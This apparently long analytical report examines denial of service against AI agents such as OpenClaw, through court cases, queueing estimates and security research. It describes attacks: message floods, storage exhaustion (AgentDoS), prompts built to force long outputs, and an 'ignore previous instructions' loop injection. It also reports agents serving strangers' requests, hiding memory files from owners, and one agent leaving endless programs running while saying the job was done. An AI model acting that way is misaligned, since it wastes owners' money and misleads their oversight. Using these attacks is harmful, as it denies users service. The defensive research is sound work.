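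Agents can run up costs by mistake. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, warns that an agent may repeat a task in a loop, keep calling the same tool, or keep retrying something that fails. It discusses the resulting costs under the heading "denial of wallet", although they can arise without an attacker, who only makes them more likely. People can also overspend through ordinary work. *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that the Army had brought back limits after troops used up their allowances faster than expected.

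If all of these count as denial of wallet, and denial of wallet counts as denial of service, then "denial of service" becomes too broad to be useful, because it applies whenever an organisation exceeds its AI budget.

It makes more sense to define denial of service by whether other people's use exhausted the money than by whether there was an attacker. Ten thousand curious television viewers can empty a shop's budget as thoroughly as an attacker can, so their messages would count. Kelly and colleagues used a narrower definition, limited to intentional acts.

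When an agent uses up its budget through its own error, that is a malfunction rather than a denial of service. Suppose an accounting agent spends a weekend retrying a payment that cannot succeed, and by Monday it has used up the money for its model calls. The staff have lost a service they needed, but not because anyone else used it up. Whether the Army's case counts as a denial of service depends on details of the allowances. If one unit's heavy use emptied a pool that another unit also relied on, then one group of authorised users denied service to another, which is the situation Gligor defined in the 1980s. If the troops simply needed more than the Army had bought, the supply was inadequate.

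Some cases have more than one cause. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, an agent kept answering the same emails. A stranger who had written to it once would have caused the first reply, and the agent's configuration would have caused the rest. The bill wouldn't show which replies had which cause, because tokens cost the same whatever triggered them. Deliberate attacks are also hard to recognise because, as Hoff warned, an attacker can easily disguise them as legitimate use.

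The Isle of Man centre recommends capping tool calls, retries and spending whether or not there is an attacker. An owner who sets no caps and tells the agent to answer everyone has arguably agreed to pay for whatever messages arrive.

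## The view that an agent open to strangers is working as configured

On this view, an agent that answers everyone because its owner told it to is working as configured. A flood of messages is heavy demand, and an owner who doesn't want it can change a setting.

A café that offers free coffee to anyone who walks in may run out by noon. Regulars who come later get none, but nobody has attacked the café, and the manager can end the offer the next day. The owner of an agent that answers strangers has made a similar offer. People who message it can't tell when to stop, because they can't see the owner's budget, the remaining quota or how many other people are writing.

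Developers have a practical reason to hold this view. They handle a vulnerability report by finding the error in the program and correcting it. An agent that answers strangers because its owner added an asterisk to the list of accepted senders contains no such error. Developers could only prevent this by removing the open setting, which shops and support desks need.

A slow answer doesn't prove that there was a denial-of-service attack either. An owner who lets anyone message an agent that runs on one small provider account has arguably just bought too little capacity.

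### OpenClaw as a personal assistant

After *Agents of Chaos* appeared, OpenClaw's maintainers objected that the researchers had tested a personal assistant for one user as if it were a public service. The project's documentation supports that description of OpenClaw. In May 2026 it described a "single-user, personal-assistant model" with one trusted operator for each gateway, and warned that a gateway does not protect hostile users of a shared agent from one another. It recommended separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate machines, for people who don't trust each other.

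OpenClaw's security policy lists public internet exposure as out of scope for vulnerability reports, along with "Using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to". The exclusion for public exposure appears to date from 30 January 2026, according to a copy of the policy with dated lines. That is three days before the study began, so the maintainers did not write it in response to the study.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup "does not implement the OpenClaw security recommendations", which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. They call the setup a "homebrewed" system with many agents and many users. They also changed the default settings to give the agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights.

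They defend their work by saying they wanted to reproduce situations that publicly deployed agents will inevitably face, in which people try to break them. They compare their method to penetration testing, where one concrete failure is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also say they did not set out to criticise an unfinished product.

The maintainers' objection is a sound answer to any claim that strangers can easily exhaust OpenClaw when its owner follows the recommendations, because the study didn't test that setup. It weakens the study's own conclusion less, because the study records what happened when a group of people could write to agents with few restrictions. The software lets owners accept messages from anyone, and some have good reasons to do so.

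The recommended use has also broadened since the study. By July 2026 OpenClaw's documentation allowed either a single operator or "a team whose members trust each other", and described group chats as a supported use within such a team. OpenClaw advises anyone who hosts several users or organisations to run a separate, isolated gateway for each. Strangers who email a public address don't fit either arrangement, since the owner has no reason to trust them.

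The advice about separate gateways would still help a shop in one way. If its public agent had its own gateway and provider account, strangers could not use up the quota of the staff's assistant. But customers would still share the public agent with everyone else who writes to it.

### Defects and volume

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, commonly forbid participants from testing a service by flooding it, because the test could make the service unavailable to its users. Developers also learn little from a successful flood beyond the fact that the service has a limited capacity.

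OpenClaw doesn't pay for bug reports, though its maintainers still ask people to disclose flaws. They accept that some kinds of denial of service are vulnerabilities. In one case listed in GitLab's database of security advisories, OpenClaw decoded certain media files before checking their decoded size, so an attacker could send an oversized file and make it allocate a large amount of memory. OpenClaw had a size limit but applied it too late, so the developers could fix the problem by changing the code.

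A thousand ordinary emails to an open agent involve no comparable error. Each is within the size limit, and the software handles it as the owner asked. If someone reported such a flood as a vulnerability, the maintainers could reasonably reply that the code has nothing to fix.

Asking whether an agent is working as configured is a sensible way to decide who should deal with a problem. But an agent can work exactly as configured and still be too busy answering strangers to give its users the service they need.

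### An agent that has to stay open

Limiting an agent to approved senders works well for owners who opened it to everyone by mistake or for convenience, but it helps least the owners who have the strongest reason to keep it open. A shop whose agent exists to answer strangers would block new customers along with the flood of messages, and those customers would be no better off than if the flood had kept them out.

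Even if the asterisk makes everyone who writes an authorised user, there can still be a denial of service under Gligor's definition from the 1980s, which covers authorised users who crowd each other out. And if a shop tells customers its agent will reply within minutes, they have grounds to complain when it doesn't, unlike the café's regulars, who were never promised coffee at one o'clock.

Another objection is that owners don't choose all of their settings. Many probably keep the defaults, and in that case the developers' choices are part of the product. The objection is weak for OpenClaw's open sender list, which stays off until the owner turns it on. It is stronger for the defaults that apply once a stranger can message the agent: direct requests require an answer, everyone's direct messages go into one shared session, and a run can last 48 hours.

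Another default lets the agent run commands on its host machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's documentation describes this as suitable for a single trusted operator and calls it "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". That is a reasonable choice for a personal assistant. But an owner who adds the asterisk changes only who can message the agent, and may keep several defaults that the developers chose for an agent with one trusted user. Owners who know about OpenClaw's audit command can use it to check the security settings and correct some of them.

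Settings also explain only part of what an agent does. In one case study, Shapira and colleagues had non-owners ask two agents to run commands, move files and use internet services. The agents did most of what they were asked if it didn't look harmful, even when it had no evident purpose and did nothing for the owner. One person asked an agent to find a way to put an image on the web. The researchers consider such requests, at the least, an exploitation of the owner's tokens. The owner's settings allowed this work but the owner hadn't asked for it, so "working as configured" describes the software accurately but is misleading about what the owner wanted.

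### Whether an open inbox is permission

A defender of this view could say that the owner's wishes don't matter, because anyone who leaves an inbox open consents to whatever arrives. Courts examined this argument about ordinary email long before AI agents existed. No court seems to have ruled yet on flooding an AI agent, so the email cases apply only by analogy.

The English case is the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). It was the UK's first reported criminal case about a denial-of-service attack, according to *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons. David Lennon was 16 when Domestic and General, the company he worked for, dismissed him after three months. In January 2004 he downloaded a "mail-bombing" program and set it to send the company emails until someone stopped it. Most gave the human resources manager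 as the sender, and each also went to a list of other employees. During the last few hours he used different addresses to get past attempts to block him. The judgment gives an estimate of about five million emails received, but elsewhere it refers to half a million sent. Lennon said that he wanted to cause a "bit of a mess up" and did not think it was a crime.

Prosecutors charged Lennon with making an unauthorised modification to a computer, arguing that the emails had added data to the company's servers. His lawyers replied that the servers were there to receive emails, so the company had consented to each email and therefore to all of them. The district judge ruled that there was no case to answer. The ruling drew heavy criticism in the legal and popular press, according to SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks*, an article for technology lawyers.

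The High Court reversed the decision. Mr Justice Jack agreed that people who run a computer that can receive email normally consent to others sending it. He compared them to a householder, who lets members of the public walk up the path for a legitimate reason but does not consent "to having his letter box choked with rubbish". In his view, the company's implied consent did not cover emails sent to interrupt its system rather than to communicate with it.

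He also suggested imagining that Lennon had asked the human resources manager for permission first. She would have wondered why he bothered to ask if he wanted to email her about losing his job, but she would have given a very different answer if he had asked to send half a million emails.

The defence had argued that nobody could say how many emails Lennon could send before they became unauthorised. Mr Justice Jack answered that the court should consider Lennon's conduct as a whole. Lennon had started the flood with a single action and meant to disrupt the company from the beginning, so even his first email was unauthorised.

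The other judge, Lord Justice Keene, dealt directly with the argument from configuration. He distinguished emails that the recipient merely doesn't want from bulk emails that overwhelm the server. He thought owners who do nothing to exclude merely unwanted emails may have consented to them, but he would not infer consent to a flood from a server's "open as opposed to a restricted configuration".

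The judges sent the case back to the district judge without finding Lennon guilty. The district judge still had to decide whether Lennon knew that he lacked permission. Parliament has since widened the offence.

By the same reasoning, an owner who adds an asterisk to a list of accepted senders has not agreed to a flood of messages. Smaller nuisances are harder to judge. If a student asks a shop's agent to correct one essay, the message seems to fail Mr Justice Jack's test, because the shop's owner would probably have refused if asked first. However, the student wants a reply and has not overwhelmed the agent, and Lord Justice Keene thought that an owner who accepts messages from anyone may have to put up with messages of that kind. The view that the agent is working as configured is more convincing for the essay than for the flood.

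### Permission to write and damage from writing

In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union of North America* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit distinguished more sharply between the sender's permission and the recipient's harm. Pulte, a home builder, dismissed a construction worker in September 2009, and the union claimed that he had lost his job for wearing a union T-shirt. According to Pulte, the union then hired an automatic dialling service and urged its members to email three executives. Thousands of calls and emails followed, and customers could not reach the sales offices. Pulte's email system limited the number of messages in an inbox, so once the inboxes were full, employees could not read business emails or send their own.

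Pulte sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US computer crime law that also allows private claims, alleging that the union had entered its systems without authorisation. The judges rejected this claim because Pulte let anyone phone or email its offices without a password. They noted that Pulte did not allege that one or several emails would have been unauthorised.

Pulte's other claim, that the union had intentionally caused damage, survived. The Act defines damage broadly to include making data or a computer system less sound or less available. The judges concluded that this includes a transmission that "diminishes a plaintiff's ability to use data or a system". They contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a court dismissed a woman's claim over unwanted text messages. She had not alleged that the messages stopped her from sending or receiving others.

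So a sender can have permission to write and still cause damage by writing too much. The decision is also relevant to owners whose own settings make a flood worse, because the judges remarked that Pulte's email system seemed "idiosyncratic" but did not treat the limit on its inboxes as an excuse for the union. But they were deciding only whether the case could continue, and had to assume that Pulte's account was true.

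The Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) offers more support for the view that the agent is working as configured. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 of the company's employees, criticising how it treated its staff. He took people off his list if they asked. He got past Intel's attempts to block his messages by sending from different computers, and he sent another batch after Intel told him in writing to stop.

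Intel sued for trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with someone's movable property. The lower courts ordered Hamidi to stop, but the Supreme Court reversed the order four to three. The majority held that this kind of trespass requires some injury to the property or to the owner's rights in it. Intel had no evidence that the emails had slowed its computers or added to the cost of running them. The majority wrote that the system "worked as designed". Employees had spent time reading the emails and trying to block them, but that did not injure the computers. The emails had also temporarily used some processing power and storage, but that was not enough without a measurable loss.

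The majority distinguished Hamidi's emails from the commercial spam in a 1997 case, which had taken up disk space and processing power that the internet provider CompuServe needed for its subscribers. The majority also discussed a case in which a rival website had searched eBay's pages about 100,000 times a day, only 1 to 2 percent of the requests eBay received. The judge ruled for eBay largely because other companies might do the same if the rival were allowed to continue. Similarly, the cost of a shop's agent giving one student free homework help is trivial, but it stops being trivial if the student tells the whole school.

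### The bill in court

Intel could not show a marginal cost, but the owner of an AI agent usually can. Justice Brown, who dissented, put Hamidi's total at up to 200,000 emails. If an agent had read all 200,000 with one model call each, at the 3.5 cents calculated earlier, its owner would have had a measurable loss of $7,000.

A larger bill might still not be enough, because the majority wanted a loss that came from harm to the computers or from being unable to use them. Justice Kennard, who agreed with the majority, raised a closer comparison. Someone makes occasional personal calls to a mobile phone, and the phone's owner, who pays for the service, objects, but the person who uses the phone does not. Kennard thought that, even though the owner was paying, such calls would be a trespass only if they damaged the phone or significantly impaired its usefulness or availability.

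Justice Brown argued that an owner's objection should be decisive. Intel had built its email system to make its employees productive, not as a public forum, so in her view Hamidi was free to write only until Intel told him to stop. Her argument fits an agent's owner fairly well. Leaving an address open gives strangers permission to try it, and the owner can withdraw that permission from anyone who abuses it. The majority did not accept that withdrawing permission was enough to make harmless emails a trespass.

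American computer-crime law defines "damage" as impairment and uses a separate term, "loss", for certain costs that a victim can recover. An inflated model bill looks more like loss than damage. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that federal courts in different parts of the country have differed on whether such costs must result from harm to the technology.

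These cases fit the view that denial depends on what users receive better than the view that the owner's bill is itself a denial. In both American cases, the judges asked whether people could still use the system. But neither case involved a service that cost its owner a few cents per message, and a court considering one might decide that the old distinction no longer works.

### "Serious" hindering

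The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, sets a similar threshold. Article 5 requires countries to make it a crime to seriously hinder a computer system's functioning, intentionally and without right, by means such as entering or transmitting data. The treaty's *Explanatory Report* describes the protected interest as that of operators and users in having their systems work properly. The interests of an agent's customers therefore count as well as its owner's.

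The drafters considered hindering "serious" when someone sends data in such a form, size or frequency that it significantly harms the owner's ability to use the system or communicate with others. One of their examples is a program that sends huge quantities of email to block a recipient's communications. Each country can set its own criteria, including how much of the system has to fail and for how long. The drafters recognised that large amounts of unsolicited email can be a nuisance, but thought it should be a crime only when the sender intentionally and seriously hinders communication.

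The Cybercrime Convention Committee, made up of countries and responsible for overseeing the treaty, has applied it to denial-of-service attacks. Its *T-CY Guidance Note #5 DDOS attacks* (2013) gives the example of sending a server more emails than it can handle. The committee's list of *Guidance Notes* (2025) had 14 entries by November 2025, on subjects from spam to ransomware, but none about AI.

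The commentary also treats leaving a system open to the public as permission to access it. Anyone who maintains a public website consents to other people visiting it, and a person who enters an open system does so "with right". But the drafters explain that merely sending an email to a system is not access. They deal with floods of email under Article 5, where the test is how badly the flood interferes. An open address is therefore no more of a defence under the treaty than it was for Lennon.

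The treaty is harder to apply to a flood that only increases the bill. If the agent keeps answering its users promptly, nobody has hindered it in the ordinary sense. The separate offence of computer-related fraud covers financial loss, but only when the offender dishonestly seeks an economic gain. A vandal who sends ten thousand pointless questions to an agent that can handle them might therefore commit neither offence, depending on the country's law.

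### What intent adds

Intent matters a great deal in these cases. Mr Justice Jack treated Lennon's first email as unauthorised because of what Lennon meant to do with the rest. In the Pulte case, the judges required the union to have a conscious purpose of causing damage, but not to know exactly what its campaign would do to the company's systems. They inferred that purpose partly from the union's call to "fight back" and its use of automatic dialling. Under the Convention, the offender must intend serious hindering.

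These rules protect people who write to an agent in good faith. Each of the ten thousand television viewers in the earlier example sends the shop's agent one polite question without knowing how many others are doing the same. Prosecuting them would be absurd. Nobody organised the viewers, whereas the union organised its members' campaign, and Lennon's emails formed a single course of conduct because he sent them all.

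An owner also has practical reasons to find out whether a flood of messages is deliberate. Curious viewers will lose interest within a few days, but a rival may return next month from different addresses. The owner may want to apologise to the viewers for a slow reply, but block the rival and keep evidence for the police.

The intent behind a flood doesn't determine whether there was a denial of service. Suppose a rival sends the shop's agent a hundred thousand messages and the agent handles them all without keeping any customer waiting. The rival may be guilty of an attempt, which Article 11 of the Convention also covers, although countries can opt out of that rule, but no customer was denied service. The television viewers may keep a customer from getting an answer in time without meaning any harm.

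## Whether a flood of messages delays or stops the owner's service

The number of strangers needed to delay a customer depends on how fast the agent works and how busy it already is. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate. The following example uses an imaginary agent and illustrative figures.

The agent handles one message at a time, in order of arrival. Each takes 30 seconds on average, so the agent can handle 120 an hour. Its owner sends 10 an hour. If messages arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard formula for a single server gives the average time between sending a message and getting the answer:

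average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are in messages per hour, so the result is in hours. With only the owner's messages it is 1/110 of an hour, or about 33 seconds, and nearly all of that is work on the message itself. Messages from outsiders lengthen it:

| Outsiders' messages per hour | All messages per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 33 seconds |
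| 50 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 110 | 6 minutes |
| 105 | 115 | 12 minutes |
| 130 | 140 | Keeps growing |

Fifty outside messages an hour delay each answer to the owner by an average of less than half a minute, but going from 100 to 105 an hour adds another six minutes. An agent that is busy almost all the time has little spare time to catch up when several messages arrive together. These averages apply once the queue has settled, which can take many hours at such loads, so a short flood causes less delay.

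An average also hides the unluckiest cases. In the same model, the share of messages that take longer than a time t is

e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t)

A customer might write at 4:50 to correct an address before the van leaves at 5:00. With 100 outside messages an hour, the average answer takes six minutes, but the chance that an answer takes more than ten is e^(−10 × 1/6), or about 0.19. Nearly one such customer in five would miss the van, compared with almost none without the outside messages.

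With 130 outside messages an hour, the agent's backlog grows by 20 messages an hour. After six hours, 120 messages are waiting, and a new one waits an hour unless the software puts the owner's messages first. If the flood then stops, the agent needs 65 minutes rather than an hour to catch up, because the owner's messages keep coming.

Messages that take longer to handle have the same effect as more messages. If each message took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the agent could handle only 60 an hour, and 50 from outsiders would be enough to use up its capacity.

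### One session or many

OpenClaw's defaults come close to this single queue, since direct messages from every channel share one session, which has one run at a time. But a flood that would cause an hour-long backlog in the simple model can instead cause lost messages in OpenClaw, which keeps at most twenty messages waiting in a session and drops the oldest when more arrive. At 30 seconds each, a message that gets its turn has waited about ten minutes at most. If 140 messages arrive each hour and the agent can handle 120, OpenClaw must drop at least 20, or one in seven, and one of those may be the owner's urgent request.

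When OpenClaw instead adds a new message to the current run, the queue gets shorter, but the model may read a stranger's question in the middle of the owner's task.

Separate sessions for each sender help a great deal. At the minimum default of eight parallel runs, the agent could handle 960 messages an hour if the machine and the model's provider can run eight jobs as fast as one. At 140 messages an hour, only one or two runs would usually be in progress, and the owner would hardly notice the strangers' messages. Keeping all eight runs busy would take about 950 outside messages an hour, or 16 a minute.

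A single sender would find it difficult to fill all eight places, because each session has only one run at a time. Someone who sends a thousand emails from one address mostly delays their own answers. Filling all eight places takes at least eight addresses, which are easy to get, but it may take only eight messages if each one causes the agent to start a job that lasts for hours. The protection depends on how the mail reaches the agent. OpenClaw's trigger for existing mailboxes starts a separate session for every message, so a single address would be enough there.

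All of this is calculated from documented settings. No published study seems to have measured how long an agent's owner waits while strangers flood the agent with ordinary messages. Researchers have instead filled agents' storage, started tasks that don't end, and slowed the servers that run the models.

### Full mailboxes and full disks

In the trial of live agents by Shapira and colleagues, about ten emails put a mail server out of service. Natalie Shapira, acting as an outsider, asked two agents separately to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added to it after every exchange. Neither told its owner, who checked the server and saw storage use rise each time. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the owner confirmed that the mail server was in a "denial-of-service state",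 and she stopped the test.

Ten such attachments total 100 megabytes, or 0.5% of each agent's 20 gigabytes of storage, so the limit they reached was probably in the mail system rather than on the agent's disk. Large attachments could also have filled a mailbox with no agent behind it, much as the union's emails filled the inboxes at Pulte. The memory files are more specific to agents, but they did not cause this failure. The owners talked to their agents mainly through Discord, so they could presumably still reach them while email was down, but people who had only the email address could not.

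A full mailbox stays full until someone deletes something, whereas a long queue shortens by itself once the messages stop. An attacker can also fill a mailbox slowly, since ten large emails take up the same room whether they arrive in a minute or over a month. An owner who watches only for sudden bursts of messages would miss the slow attack.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, provides the most systematic evidence on storage. They built a tool called AgentDoS and ran it on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces, including AutoGPT and Dify but not OpenClaw. AgentDoS searches an agent's source code for storage operations that a user's request might influence, and determines when the agent frees the memory or disk space. A language model then writes requests meant to trigger those operations. The tool sends them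 to the agent, measures the resources each one uses, and has the model rewrite the most promising ones. It records a vulnerability when the agent stops responding.

The researchers found that an attacker's best method depends on when the agent frees the space:

- **After each reply.** The attacker has to exhaust the memory with one request. One agent would load the same huge web page as often as a single message asked it to, keeping every copy until it had finished.
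- **At the end of a chat.** The attacker can build up data over many messages. Another agent kept the result of every database search in memory for as long as the chat lasted.
- **Never.** The attacker can start as many chats as necessary. One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 megabytes, and allowed only about ten messages in a chat. But it never deleted the files, so about 34 downloads in a series of new chats would fill a 10-gigabyte disk.

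AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents. Each was confirmed by checking that the agent no longer responded, which is strong evidence that outsiders can stop many agents completely. However, the researchers made failure easier by giving each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 of disk if its developers had not specified a minimum. They also supplied web files of about 30 gigabytes for the agents to fetch. A server with more memory and disk space would take longer to fill.

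The requests were also unlike ordinary messages, since a customer who asks about a parcel doesn't make the agent download 30 gigabytes. Luo and colleagues found a case closer to plain conversation when they checked a sample of operations that AgentDoS had not flagged. An agent called RAGFlow stored the model's answers, at roughly 2 kilobytes each. The researchers estimated that exhausting its resources this way would take more than 24 hours of continuous requests, and judged the attack impractical. At 2 kilobytes a message, the imaginary agent that handles 120 messages an hour would take nearly five years to fill a 10-gigabyte disk. Ordinary text is therefore unlikely to fill an agent's disk, though attachments, downloads and tool results can.

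Storage attacks can also mislead an owner about who is responsible. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who uses up nearly all the space and then leaves. The agent fails when the next legitimate user makes a normal request, and judging by the records, that user seems to have caused the failure. An owner investigating a failure would have to check how the space filled up, not just the last request.

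Developers can fix many of these problems. AutoGPT, for example, now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each working folder to 1 gigabyte, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Most of the 36 vulnerabilities are therefore code defects, like the OpenClaw media-file flaw, so they differ from a flood of small emails.

### Tasks with no end

An outsider can also occupy an agent with a single message that starts work with no natural end. Shapira and colleagues became interested in this after an accident. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down, which was the only loss of service in the incident. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

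The researchers then tried to create such a loop on purpose. A non-owner asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The non-owner next asked Ash to keep updating a file and checking its age. Ash started two small programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems but left both programs running. A third attempt, in which Ash contacted another agent called Flux, lasted about six minutes. Flux treated its own messages as coming from a second copy of itself, then ended the exchange.

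In the last attempt, the non-owner told both agents to respond whenever the other posted a message, and to add a follow-up question each time. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens by then. In the current version, they report that it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The Decoder's news report *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeats the nine-day figure. The current figure is more reliable, since the researchers revised it and link to logs of the conversation.

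Even the older account describes a light load, since 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour. Four model calls that each included a full set of OpenClaw's instruction and memory files would use about that many tokens, so the count probably leaves out what the agents had to reread each time. Neither version reports that anyone had to wait for an answer, so the case is weak evidence of delay. It does show that an outsider can set an owner's agents to work on something the owner never asked for, and that the work can continue after the conversation ends.

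The agent kept answering the same emails even without an attacker, because its instructions didn't specify when an email was finished. The researchers first told it to find its own way to track its replies, then restricted it to unread mail.

A fault like this could delay an owner more than the two agents' conversation did. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. Suppose an agent answered every old email again at each check, taking 30 seconds for each. With twenty emails, it would spend ten minutes of every half hour on people it had already answered. With sixty, it would never finish, even if nobody wrote to it again. Each stranger's email would then delay the owner by half a minute at every check until someone noticed the fault.

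Researchers studied induced loops well before OpenClaw existed. In *Breaking Agents* (2024), Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested agents on 144 tasks, using a language model to simulate the agents' tools. They ended each request with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and repeat the last action many times. This raised the failure rate from 15.3 to 59.4 percent for agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 9.1 to 32.1 percent for agents based on the more capable GPT-4.

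In most of these tests the harmful instruction was part of the user's own request, which a stranger normally can't change. The more relevant test used a working agent for Gmail. The instruction to repeat succeeded 20 percent of the time when it was in an email that the agent read, compared with 90 percent when it was in the user's request. An emailed instruction to do something irrelevant succeeded 60 percent of the time. The models are long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Zhang and colleagues counted failed tasks but did not measure delays. On the user-centred view, a failed task can still be a denial of service if a stranger's email caused the failure.

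### Slowing the model itself

Some owners run the language model on their own hardware instead of paying a provider. Strangers' messages then compete with the owner's for processors and memory, even if the agent keeps their sessions separate.

In *ThinkTrap*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for short prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. They needed no access to the model's inner workings. Their program converts a short list of numbers into a prompt of about 20 tokens, sends it to the model and measures the length of the answer. It then adjusts the numbers repeatedly, keeping changes that produce longer answers. For several models, finding a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens took a few minutes and cost a few cents.

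The researchers then attacked their own server, which ran a small DeepSeek model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent 100 of these prompts at ten a minute, a rate chosen to stay within common request limits. Each prompt added about four minutes of computation. After about 80 prompts, the busiest card was running out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. The paper's introduction reports larger effects on a server with 16 processors, where five prompts a minute made responses up to 100 times slower and cut output to as little as 1 percent of normal.

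Measured as in the queueing example, ten prompts a minute added about 40 minutes of work every minute. A server can do some of that work in parallel, but not nearly enough to keep up. The attack therefore needs very few messages to overload a server, because each one takes so long to process.

Other experiments mixed hostile requests with normal ones:

- In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), hostile prompts that made up 1 percent of requests took 20.7 percent of a server's computing time. At 5 percent of requests they took 48.3 percent, when the server allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens.
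- In *Chatter Attack* (2026), a server received requests at a fixed rate, such as 20 a minute. When a tenth of them were hostile, the wait for the first word of an answer was two to three times as long as normal.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found much less harm from this kind of attack. They sent normal requests and requests designed to produce endless answers to a server using vLLM, widely used software for running models. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were hostile, normal users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for the first word. They attribute the small delay to continuous batching, in which the server works on many answers at once and admits a new request as soon as any other finishes. A very long answer occupies one place, while short requests keep moving through the rest.

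That protection fails when the server runs out of memory. The server stores data for every answer in progress, and longer answers take up more memory. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that first fills this memory with long answers and then sends just enough requests to keep it full. New requests have to wait, and the server repeatedly interrupts answers and redoes part of the work. On one model, 180 hostile requests costing about 75 cents raised the average wait for the first word from 0.15 to 11 seconds. On another, the average wait rose from 0.13 to 98 seconds. Some older attacks also caused waits of more than ten seconds in the same tests, although Wang and colleagues call such attacks largely ineffective.

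Spare memory seems to explain much of the disagreement. A server with plenty of it can generate long answers without delaying others much, while a small server soon fills up, as the one with four consumer cards did. Wang and colleagues found that spreading the model over more graphics cards weakened their attack, and that eight cards provided enough memory to defeat it. As in the queueing example, extra messages do little harm until the agent is near capacity. A hobbyist who runs a model on one card is therefore more vulnerable than a company that uses many.

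Whether these waits amount to a denial of service depends on what the user needs. Eleven seconds is a long pause in a live chat, but someone who has sent an email would not notice it. In a run with three model calls, a wait of 98 seconds before each would delay the answer by nearly five minutes. That is acceptable for a question about a jumper, but perhaps not for the address change. A request that fails is more clearly a denial of service. Li and colleagues sent their server only hostile prompts, but ordinary users' requests could have failed too once the server's memory ran out.

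Most owners pay a provider to run the model, so the results apply less directly to them. Providers have far more hardware and keep each customer's work separate, so Luo and colleagues think attacks on the model are unlikely to make an agent much less available to its other users. Their argument is reasonable for the provider's servers, but a long answer still occupies the agent that is waiting for it. If the owner's message is next in the same session, it waits too, however much hardware the provider has.

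### Measuring the owner's wait

An experiment with ordinary messages would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give an agent a public address and have its owner send ten requests an hour, some with real deadlines. They would also send everyday questions from other addresses at 50, 100 and then 130 an hour, with no oversized files or prompts designed to produce long answers. They would record when each of the owner's requests was answered, whether the answer was right, and whether the software had dropped or summarised the request. Running the test with one shared session and again with separate sessions would show how much sharing a session affects the owner's service.

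They would also need a run without any outsiders, so that they could blame the flood only for the additional failures.

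## What one message costs and how far a sender can raise it

The model processes the whole conversation on every call, so a short message late in a long conversation can cost many times as much as the same message at the start.

### Rereading the conversation

Let P be the number of tokens in the context on the first call, and T the number that each call adds to the history. T covers the sender's next message, the agent's reply and any tool results. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, and the third reads P + 2T. Over N calls, the total is

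total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because the model processes each addition again on every later call.

Suppose P is 10,000 tokens, T is 500, and input costs an illustrative $3 per million tokens. A conversation of 100 calls uses 3.475 million input tokens and costs $10.43. A conversation of 200 calls uses 11.95 million and costs $35.85, more than three times as much for twice the length. The first call costs 3 cents, the hundredth nearly 18 cents, and the two-hundredth nearly 33 cents.

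A hundred strangers who each write once are cheaper to answer if each has a separate session. The model then reads 1 million tokens, which cost $3. But OpenClaw by default puts all direct messages into one shared session, so the hundred strangers would add to a single history and cost $10.43 in total. The owner's next request would also start with 60,000 tokens of context instead of 10,000, and cost 18 cents instead of 3.

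N is the number of model calls, and one message can cause several. If every message makes the agent use two tools in sequence, a hundred messages lead to 300 calls, which cost about $76 with the same P and T.

A long text also costs more the earlier it enters the conversation. If the first call in a 100-call conversation produces a tool result of 16,000 tokens, about the most that OpenClaw keeps, the model reads it in each of the 99 later calls, which costs $4.75. If the same result arrives just before the last call, the model reads it once, for about 5 cents.

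Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in a small test reported in *Persistent Billable State*. They added 400 tokens of useless text to the results of a document-search tool. When they padded only the first result, each of the next three calls read 404 to 407 more tokens than the matching call in a normal session. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens, much as the formula predicts.

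### Current prices, caching and summaries

The strongest current models cost more than $3 per million input tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million input tokens cost $8 on that model and a million output tokens cost $40, a fifth less than on the version before it. Input tokens read from the cache cost $0.20 per million.

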